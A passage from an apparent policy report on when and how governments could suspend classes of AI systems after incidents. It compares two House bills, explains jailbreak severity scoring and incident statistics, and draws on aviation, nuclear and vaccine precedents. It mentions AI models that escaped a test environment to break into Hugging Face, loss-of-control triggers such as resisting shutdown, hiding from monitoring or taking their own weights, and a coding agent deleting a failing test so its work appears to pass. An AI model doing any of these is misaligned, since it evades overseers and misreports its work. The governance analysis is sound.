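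The advantage of an export order is speed, since both models were offline within hours of Lutnick's letter. But the law governs transfers to foreigners, so it is poorly suited to stopping a system that is dangerous when Americans use it. If a shopping agent were sending its users' money to criminals, an export order would protect only the foreign users. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

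Anthropic also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Its options in court were limited, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the statute. The legal-technology company that sued over Fable 5 argued that the order exceeded the statute, but later dropped its case.

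### Two bills in the House

Two bipartisan bills introduced on July 23, 2026 would give the government a specific power to suspend AI systems. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces one of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), to a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act mostly concerns audits and transparency, but its section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model (one of those trained with the most computing power) if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

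The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary would have to explain the urgency in writing. The company could then apply for a hearing, where the government would have to hand over all the information it had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary could issue a final order only after the hearing, or if the company had not requested one in time. The final order would need a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would have to include an assessment that uses them. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making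 a new finding.

Until a final order is issued, no court could block a provisional one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, a judge may never review it. A final order would stay in force during a lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to take measures proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied, and the government would check that it had. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the company's petition for reconsideration,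 and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The bill doesn't settle whether an appeal to a court would pause the order.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ground | Imminent catastrophic risk, with or without an incident | An incident that has already occurred |
| Company's first challenge | Hearing: apply within 10 days, decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours, decision within 5 days |
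| Court | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | D.C. Circuit appeals court, within 60 days of the order |
| Congress | Receives the order within 3 days | Receives a report, with no deadline |
| Largest penalty for disobeying an order | $10 million per violation per day; for wilful breach, a fine of up to $1 million, 10 years in prison, or both | $20 million per day |
| Other federal routes | Closed, where the ground is imminent catastrophic risk | Left open |

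Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act is the more useful of the two for a moratorium, because the Secretary could act against a company that has had no incident if its model posed the same danger. Each order would still have to name one developer and be based on a separate finding. Suspending a class of systems with thirty developers would therefore take thirty orders, and perhaps thirty hearings in the same few weeks. The Commerce Department would need a lot of technical staff to manage that.

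### The contents of an order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act also lists what an order must contain, and a designer working under another law could copy most of it. The Kill Switch bill has no such list, so an order under it could be as vague as the letter about Fable 5. A sound order needs at least six things:

- The factual basis, meaning what happened, what the evidence is and how sure officials are. A company cannot repair or dispute a fault that nobody has described to it. In a provisional order the basis can be preliminary, as long as the order makes that plain.
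- The systems covered, by name and version, and the companies that must comply. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model only where specified safeguards are missing, which would leave the well-guarded versions running. Its orders would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer keep offering the model, and that probably includes cloud companies.
- The acts required. "Suspend access" does not tell a company whether its own staff may keep using the model, or whether it has to warn customers. The order should also require the company to preserve the version that failed, because investigators may need to reproduce the failure, and engineers hurrying to repair a model can easily overwrite it.
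- A deadline for complying. A hospital may need a day or two to move its note-taking to another system, and an instant cut-off makes sense only if serious harm could happen sooner than that.
- The corrective action, if anyone knows of one. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order even when nobody does, which is sensible in the first days after an incident. Without a description of the repair, though, the company has to guess which of the government's worries it should address, as Anthropic did in June.
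- The criteria for ending the suspension. They give the company a fixed target and make it harder for officials to add demands later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to lift an order once the developer had met them.

A moratorium order should also explain why evidence about the system that failed applies to the other systems it covers, and how a developer can show that its own system does not have the fault. Neither bill requires these explanations. An order without them is open to the criticism that defeated the first deepwater drilling ban.

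### Suspensions by agreement among companies

Companies could also halt a class of systems themselves. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They then study the capability, add safeguards and resume only when they meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the plan. In the first, developers pause only because of public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they promise to pause whenever a shared auditor fails any of their models. In the fourth, the law requires them to take part. The plan covers research as well as deployment and is triggered by a failed test, but an incident could also trigger it.

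Developers know their own models better than any regulator does, so a scheme like this could be faster and more precise than a government order. Its weakness is that a company that stays out can win customers from those that join.

The scheme also runs into antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they sell. A joint halt is such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety, and Alaga and Schuett saw this as a major obstacle. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Soares reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made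 illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, and they concern the pace of development, not a halt after an incident. Still, a signed promise to withdraw products together would give a plaintiff much better evidence of an agreement than a few public statements do. The companies' best defence would probably be that the halt, unlike an open-ended slowdown, was short and responded to a documented fault.

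Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until such guidance exists, companies face less antitrust risk if they share technical facts about the fault and each decides alone whether to stop. A binding government order reduces the risk further, because a company that obeys one has not made an agreement with its competitors. An official's informal encouragement gives much less protection. So even if every developer were willing to stop, they might want a regulator to order them to.

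### The risk of political misuse

Many people worry that officials would use an emergency power against companies they dislike. The Fable 5 order gives them some grounds, because it applied to a single company that had quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier in the year, and outsiders cannot check the official denial that the quarrel and the order were connected.

The bills would not remove this risk, because both leave the decision to a member of the president's cabinet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint an under secretary for AI security and would have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice. The Secretary could also choose the officer who runs the hearing. Even a provisional order that was later overturned could do damage, because 45 days offline is long enough for customers to move to a rival.

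Supporters of a statute reply that governments already suspend AI systems without one. Rep. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), its announcement of the Kill Switch bill, that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. On this view, a statute gives officials little new power and requires them to explain their decisions.

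The Fable 5 case is a rough test of that reply. If section 8 of the FRONTIER Act had governed the June 12 order, Lutnick would have had to state its basis and the criteria for ending it, and either give notice or explain in writing why there was no time. Congress would have had the order by June 15, but members were still asking for its legal basis on June 18. In a short suspension, a company gets most of its protection from what officials must write down on the first day. The hearing and court review would probably have made no difference in this case, because the controls ended after 18 days and the department could have taken up to 40 to hold a hearing and decide.

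The reply also depends on preventing officials from using other powers to restrict models. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But an official could get around this by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and a court would have to decide whether that was really a claim about catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch bill would add a new power without limiting existing ones, such as export controls.

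Two changes would improve the FRONTIER Act. First, it could require a judge to review provisional orders within days, which would reduce safety little if the orders stayed in force until the judge ruled. Second, it could require officials to explain why they are suspending one company's model when its competitors' models can do the same things. That was Anthropic's main complaint, and answering it would also require officials to consider whether to suspend the whole class.

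Politics can also keep a dangerous system running if its maker has friends in government. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could still decide not to act.

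## Deciding whether an incident justifies a suspension

Having the power to suspend AI systems does not settle when to use it. After an incident a regulator has five questions to answer, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. How severe was the harm, or how severe could it have been?
2. Did an AI system cause it?
3. Do other systems in the class share the fault?
4. Is the failure likely to happen again before someone fixes it?
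5. Would a lesser measure be enough?

If the answer to the third question is no, the regulator may still suspend the product that failed but cannot justify a moratorium. That question tends to take the longest to answer, so in the first days the regulator will usually have to rely on an estimate of how likely the answer is to be yes.

### The tests in order

Actual harm is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be a poor guide to severity. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria on ten AI incidents to see which incidents called for an international response. In one case, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The harm scored 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the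 flaw. The test was modest, with only ten cases scored by the people who wrote the criteria, and the criteria were not meant for suspensions. Still, a suspension trigger that counted only actual harm would overlook near misses like this one.

Gomez and colleagues favor acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the cause and the result. For example, a developer may learn that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, but it cannot see what that person does next. There is a precedent in public health, where countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

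Small harms can also add up. At the peak of the Grok affair, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and each image alone might score only 2 or 3. A regulator should therefore assess incidents with the same root cause together, as EU rules already require of banks when their computer systems fail. Gomez and colleagues judged the Grok images severe enough in total to escalate, even though no single category of harm scored above 3 on the scale's written descriptions, which did not properly cover distress or loss of dignity.

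The usual test for causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Gomez and colleagues' criteria excluded the case. The test fails for harms spread thinly over many people. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and some of them would show the same signs without ChatGPT. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change from the usual rate, which is how banks watch for fraud. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure and then publish the data continuously, whereas today they release occasional snapshots.

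To show that several systems share a fault, investigators can look for a common component, such as the same underlying model, or try to reproduce the failure in other systems. Reproducing a failure is much easier with AI than with aircraft, because an engineer can send the same requests to thirty models in an afternoon. But a model's output varies from one run to the next, and an agent's behaviour depends on the tools and websites it uses, so a few runs without the failure do little to prove that a system lacks the fault.

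Whether an incident justifies a suspension also depends on the conditions in which it happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test the full extent of their hacking abilities. The break-in therefore showed that the models were capable of such an attack, but not that the products on sale would carry one out. To find that out, a regulator would have to repeat the test with the normal safeguards on.

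The risk of recurrence depends on the rate of incidents, the amount of use and the time needed for a repair. For example, if a fault causes five serious incidents per 10 million tasks, and the class carries out 10 million tasks a week, the regulator should expect about 15 more incidents during a three-week repair. If the repair takes a day, the expected number is below one, and a suspension might end soon after it took effect. Past rates will underestimate the risk if the failure depends on a technique that has since become public.

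The last test is whether something short of a suspension would deal with the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions slowing a model down, disabling one capability and moving users to an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders limited to certain users, purposes or channels of access. In the Grok case, switching off image generation alone might have been enough. But a lesser measure is a real alternative only if there is evidence that it works. The most harmful mistake in the 737 MAX case was assuming that a lesser measure would work.

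### Written thresholds in the two House bills

The Kill Switch and FRONTIER bills would turn the first of these tests into law in quite different ways. This comparison uses the texts of both bills before the US House of Representatives.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | An incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is "present or impending" |
| Deaths and injuries | At least 10 deaths | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
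| Financial harm | At least $100 million in economic damage | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Grounds that need no actual harm | Resisting shutdown, hiding from monitoring, or loss of control | A foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale above |
| Failures during testing | Excluded | Included |

The Kill Switch bill sets lower thresholds than the FRONTIER Act, but it counts only harm that has already happened. Its death threshold is met once ten people have died, whereas the FRONTIER Act's is met if fifty deaths are foreseeable. Past harm is easy to verify, but a trigger based on it alone comes too late for those already harmed. A forecast allows earlier action but is easier to dispute, especially since the FRONTIER Act does not say how probable a "material" risk has to be. One official might act on a 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack, while another might wait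 for 30%. The Commerce Department could reduce this inconsistency by publishing the probability it intends to use.

Neither set of figures would cover moderate harm. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people and $1 billion, and Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that psychologically harmed 10,000 users could fall below both. The Grok images, the ChatGPT data leak and the Cruise accident would probably also have fallen short. Such high thresholds may be right for a power to shut down a frontier model, but most of the suspensions so far would still have needed some other law.

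The Kill Switch bill's loss-of-control triggers have the opposite problem, because the general definition covers any model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The triggers include incidents most people would want to know about, such as a model altering its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission. But read literally, the general definition also includes a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear to pass. If such behaviour is at all common, the Secretary of Homeland Security could find a qualifying incident in almost any week, and the only real limit on orders would be the bill's requirement that they be proportionate.

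The exclusion of testing is harder to defend. Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, described the bill as an answer to a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Yet the bill might not cover that incident, which began inside a test and, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could answer the testing objection by pointing out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

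Legislators have a good reason to exclude some test events. Developers ought to test their models aggressively, and they will test less if a bad result can shut down their business. The exclusion could be limited to events that stay inside the test environment, so that anything that reaches outside systems counts. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this in its reporting rules, where a loss of control counts even during a test. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted the Act to go further and was seeking new language on containment because of the Hugging Face incident.

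### The jailbreak severity scale

Death counts and dollar figures are of little use for a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, meaning how many kinds of attack the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
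- discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic's later draft, which covers only hacking, combines the four scores into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because no quick repair exists, or because a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

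The scale measures capability gain against whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, when nothing else could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would score zero, because every security scanner can find Log4Shell.

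Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools works well for deciding which jailbreak a developer should fix first. It can mislead a regulator who is considering a moratorium, because those other tools include other AI models. Suppose that thirty models can all be tricked into writing the same dangerous attack. Each jailbreak would score zero, because an attacker could use any of the other 29 models, so the scale would give its lowest rating when the whole class shares the fault. A regulator deciding whether to suspend a class has to compare it with tools outside that class.

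The FRONTIER Act disregards risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt). The choice of comparison would have mattered in the dispute over whether Fable 5 could do anything that weaker models could not. Anthropic's tests of the weaker models pointed to a score at or near zero on its own scale, but those tests would have counted for little under the bill's exclusion.

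The scale also does not cover agents that fail without an attacker, and a company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in the result. A shared industry standard might help with this conflict of interest. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had proposed a similar rating modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws.

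### What a cluster of incidents can show

Several incidents close together may reveal a shared fault, or they may be bad luck. Some arithmetic helps to tell them apart, and all the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the accepted rate is one serious incident per 10 million tasks, and over 10 million tasks there are four. If the incidents are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When *m* incidents are expected, the chance of exactly *k* is

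*P*(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

With *m* = 1, the chance of four or more is 1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6), or about 1.9%.

It is tempting to conclude that the chance of a shared fault must be about 98%, but that is a mistake. The 1.9% is the chance of seeing so many incidents if nothing is wrong. To get the chance that something is wrong, the regulator also needs a prior, which is an estimate of how likely a shared fault was before anyone counted, and an idea of how many incidents such a fault would cause. Suppose the prior is 5% and a shared fault would raise the expected number to five. The chance of exactly four incidents is then 17.5% with the fault and 1.5% without it, so

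chance of a shared fault = (0.05 × 17.5%) / (0.05 × 17.5% + 0.95 × 1.5%) ≈ 38%.

That is well above the 10% threshold in the earlier example, but the result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1% instead of 5%, the same four incidents give only about 10%, and the decision could go either way. Regulators should write down their prior and the reasons for it so that others can challenge both.

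Publicity can make the count of reports badly misleading. After a first incident makes the news, users recognise similar failures, journalists look for more, and companies search their records. Suppose this doubles the share of incidents that reach the regulator. The expected number of reports is now two without a shared fault and ten with one. Four reports are much closer to two than to ten, so the chance of a shared fault falls from 38% to about 1%. A regulator who missed the change in reporting, which would be hard to notice from the reports alone, would greatly overestimate the chance of a shared fault.

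The count should exclude the first incident if that incident prompted the counting, because it was then certain to be included. That leaves three further incidents over the next 10 million tasks as evidence, which puts the chance of a shared fault at about 11%.

Regulators can reduce these errors by sorting incidents by when they happened instead of when someone reported them. They can also focus on harms too serious to go unreported, and ask developers to search old logs for cases that nobody noticed at the time. Regulators need the developers' help anyway to find out how many tasks the systems carried out. The calculation assumes independent events, so if one criminal used the same trick on four people in a day, that is closer to one incident than to four.

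### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX case tests the rest of the reasoning without the reporting problem, because airliner crashes don't go unnoticed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Within days, investigators suspected that a faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. This software, called MCAS, was on every 737 MAX and relied on one sensor at a time. The first three tests therefore had fairly clear answers by early November.

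The FAA chose a lesser measure, ordering airlines on November 7 to add instructions to their flight manuals on how pilots should respond if the nose kept dropping. The aircraft stayed in service while Boeing began to rewrite the software.

In December the FAA's analysts estimated that without a repair the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. They expected the fleet to reach some 4,800 aircraft and to last about 45 years. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a House committee released it, and many people were appalled that the FAA had let the aircraft fly.

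The decision looks less reckless when the risk is measured over a shorter period. Only about 350 of the aircraft were in service that winter, and a rough calculation from the FAA's figures puts the chance of another crash in the next five months at 1% or 2%. Many regulators would accept that risk for a few months rather than ground a popular aircraft type, and keeping the aircraft flying might have been defensible if the estimate had been right.

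The estimate was wrong because the analysts assumed that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly when the software misfired. By then it was known to have misfired on two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft, on consecutive days. The first crew recovered, but the second crashed. Two flights cannot establish a rate, and investigators knew about the first mainly because of the second. But if the true failure rate had been one in a hundred, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would have been only about 2%. If half of all crews would fail, the expected number of crashes over those five months is about fifty times higher, between a half and one.

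On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, as the FAA's instructions required, but could not turn the control wheel by hand at that speed. Those instructions, a lesser measure than grounding the aircraft, depended on crews doing something difficult in a few seconds, and nobody had tested whether ordinary crews could do it. A developer who relies on users to notice and stop a misbehaving agent makes a similar assumption, but can test with little effort whether users can do this before relying on them.

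China was the first to ground the aircraft, on March 11, pointing out that both crashed planes were new and had gone down soon after take-off. Indonesia followed the same day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European regulator did so on March 12. That evening the FAA said its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the aircraft. On March 13 Canada grounded it after examining satellite data that showed similar flight paths in the two crashes. The FAA did the same a few hours later, citing the satellite data and evidence from the wreckage.

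The FAA knew the most about the Boeing 737 MAX but was among the last regulators to ground it. China treated two similar crashes as enough reason to ground the aircraft until someone showed it was safe, while the FAA wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause. China's standard is better suited to a second incident, because a second similar failure makes a shared fault much more likely and the worst outcome is irreversible. The FAA had also certified the aircraft, so grounding it would have meant admitting its own mistake. This is a reason to give suspension decisions to officials who did not approve the product.

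The FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash mattered more than its two-day hesitation in March, which killed nobody. The earlier decision relied on an estimate that no one revisited as the repair took longer. A regulator that lets a class of AI systems keep running after an incident could guard against this by setting a date to review the decision and listing the assumptions that would reverse it if they proved false.

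### Whether harsh triggers discourage reporting

A company may hide incidents if reporting one can take its main product off the market. Developers usually see a failure first, and Gomez and colleagues observe that they also have the least incentive to report it. The company may not even have to lie, since staff can classify a failure as an ordinary bug or avoid investigating it closely. The threat of a moratorium could add to this pressure, because the company's competitors and business partners would also want it to keep quiet. If enough incidents go unreported, a stricter trigger could leave the public less safe than a lenient one.

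It helps to set the threshold for reporting an incident well below the threshold for suspension. The Kill Switch bill uses the same definition of an incident for both, so a company that files an honest report also gives officials the finding they need to shut it down. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Most reports would therefore lead to questions at most.

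Prompt disclosure also deserves some protection. International aviation rules require countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The AI bills offer less protection. Both would keep reports confidential, and the Kill Switch bill would have officials consider voluntary disclosure when they set a fine. No regulator can promise to leave a dangerous system running because its maker reported the problem. But if a company reports promptly, a law could waive fines for the failure itself and let the company try a restriction before a suspension, unless serious harm is imminent.

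Penalties for concealment have to be large compared with the cost of a suspension. Under the Kill Switch bill, failing to report would cost up to $2 million a day. The smallest company covered, with $500 million a year in revenue from its AI system, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would exceed that revenue. A hypothetical company with $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could find it cheaper to stay silent and pay the fine. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is lower, at $1 million a day for each violation. A penalty based on a share of revenue would fix this. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but not until January 2021, after both aircraft had crashed.

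Even large penalties deter only companies that expect to be caught, so regulators also need information from other people. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's own employees, report an incident confidentially. In both the Fable 5 and Cruise cases, officials learned of the problem from someone other than the company.

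## Estimating how much harm a suspension will prevent

Evasion and substitution harm both reduce the benefit of halting a class of AI systems, so a regulator has to estimate

harm prevented = harm the class would have done − harm that continues through evasion − substitution harm.

In a hypothetical example, investigators expect a class of agents to cause 100 incidents over the next month without a suspension. During a suspension, 10% of the agents' work continues illegally and causes 10 incidents. Another 70% moves to other tools that cause half as many incidents for the same work, which adds 35. People abandon the remaining 20%. The suspension therefore prevents 55 incidents. But if the other tools cause one and a half times as many incidents as the suspended agents would for the same work, they cause 105, and the suspension raises the total from 100 to 115.

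Accounting for the harm a suspension fails to prevent can reverse the decision to impose one. In the earlier example, a suspension cost $30 million, the possible harm was $300 million and the chance of a shared fault was 20%, so a suspension that prevented all the harm would save a net $30 million on average. If it prevented only 55% of the harm, the average net saving would fall to $3 million. Some substitution harm also occurs whether or not the class has a fault, for instance when a hospital goes back to typing its notes and makes more mistakes. The regulator has to subtract that harm without multiplying it by the chance of a fault, and $5 million of it would turn the saving into a loss.

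Researchers cannot observe what a suspended class of systems would have done, so they estimate it from similar places or products that carried on as before, or from a model when no such comparison group exists. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for any AI suspension so far, so the best evidence comes from cars, reactors, vaccines and stock markets.

### Harm that continues after a recall

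Carmakers recalled over 20 million vehicles in the United States in 2010, when there was no quantitative evidence that recalls made roads safer. In *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?*, Bae and Benítez-Silva combined accident records with recall data for each car model and estimated that a 10% increase in a model's recall rate reduces its accidents by roughly 1%.

The effect is probably small because most crashes aren't caused by a defect and many owners never take the car in for repair. It is also an average over all kinds of recall, so it is a poor guide to the effect of fixing a single dangerous fault. The comparison is also weakened because models aren't recalled at random. A model with many recalls may have been more dangerous to begin with, which would hide part of the benefit. Its owners may also drive more carefully after a warning letter, which would make the repairs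 look more effective than they were.

Regulators can increase the number of repairs by following up with owners of recalled cars. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) describes a study of "Safe Cars Save Lives", a regulator's digital advertising campaign. In its first year, the campaign led to about 20,700 more repairs per recall than recall orders alone would have, and the increase was larger for faulty airbags.

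### What people do instead

The most detailed evidence of substitution harm comes from Japan, which gradually shut down all its reactors by May 2012 after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of March 2011. Power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil, and electricity prices rose. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines the consequences in 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region, which had got 28% of its electricity from reactors, and by 15% in the Chugoku region, which had got 3%. These differences allowed the economists to compare cities where prices rose a lot with cities where they rose less.

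When prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity, after a delay of a month or two because they learned the new price from their bills. Most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating, so people were presumably colder in winter. In freezing weather, death rates rose more where electricity had become more expensive, and the increase was clearest for deaths from cardiovascular disease. Neidell and colleagues estimate about 320 additional deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. These cities have 28% of Japan's population, so scaling up to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths.

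Both totals are uncertain. The 1,280 deaths reflect the full average rise in prices, but the shutdown probably did not cause all of it, because prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had never had a reactor. The national figure assumes that the rest of Japan has the same weather as the 21 cities, and the weather varies widely even among those. Sapporo has about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, while the cities around Tokyo average 43. On the other hand, the study doesn't count deaths from the air pollution that the extra coal and oil produced.

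Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with the toll of the accident itself, which they put at a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. Those add up to 1,362, slightly more than 1,280, so the claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident depends on the national estimate. An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), made the claim in its abstract. The published abstract omits it, but the article still makes the comparison.

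The toll of the accident that prompted the shutdown is the wrong comparison for a regulator, because shutting down reactors could not undo that accident. The shutdown could only prevent another one, so its benefit was the toll of such an accident multiplied by the chance of one during those years. The study doesn't estimate that chance. After an AI incident, when attention is on the harm that has just occurred, regulators could easily make the same mistake of weighing a suspension against that harm.

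Research on Germany does take the risk of another accident into account. Germany also closed its reactors after Fukushima, and coal plants supplied much of the missing power. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) modelled how the country's power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because local air pollution killed more people. They concluded that officials would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

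The estimate fell considerably before publication. In the 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues had put the cost at about $12 billion a year (well over €10 billion at the time). The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its figure from that working paper. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributes a total of 5,800 deaths to the phase-out. If that covers the twelve years until the last reactors closed in 2023, it comes to fewer than 500 a year. The studies all attribute deaths to replacing reactors with coal, but anyone who uses one of these figures in a cost-benefit calculation should try the others as well.

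### Whether a pause drives people away

Even a short halt may change what people do after it ends. On April 13, 2021, US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six recipients developed rare and severe blood clots in the brain. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine by then, according to Advisory Board's *What the pause in J&J's vaccine could mean for the coronavirus epidemic* (2021). By April 21, doctors at the agencies had confirmed 15 cases of the wider clotting syndrome in almost 8 million doses, and three of the patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 of the 15 were women aged 18 to 49. On April 23, the advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, and the vaccine now carried a warning.

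The pause itself prevented or postponed only about three cases of clotting. The committee expected about 2.7 cases per million doses, and at the earlier pace roughly a million people would have been vaccinated in those ten days. The pause did more good by producing information. Doctors heard that they should not treat these clots with heparin, a common treatment for other clots, and younger women heard that they might prefer another vaccine.

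A general loss of confidence in vaccines could easily have outweighed these benefits. The committee's model predicted that resuming at half the earlier pace would prevent between 586 and 1,435 Covid deaths over six months and lead to 26 cases of the clotting syndrome. The pause's effect on safety therefore depends mainly on whether people took another vaccine or none.

Confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell. In polls cited by MacNeil and colleagues, willingness to take it dropped from 49% before the pause to 19% by April 19, while 56% to 68% of people would take one of the two rival vaccines. *Persistent drop in confidence following US recommended pause of Ad26.COV2.S vaccine administration* (Rader, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the drop lasted.

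Researchers disagree about how the pause affected vaccination across all brands. The most alarming estimate comes from a Stanford honours thesis by Kohler (2022), *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*. Kohler modelled how vaccination would have spread without the pause and concluded that 11 million more Americans would have received a vaccine by mid-June. The shortfall could have caused as many as 500 extra deaths. But the whole country paused at once, so there was no comparison group and the result depends entirely on the model.

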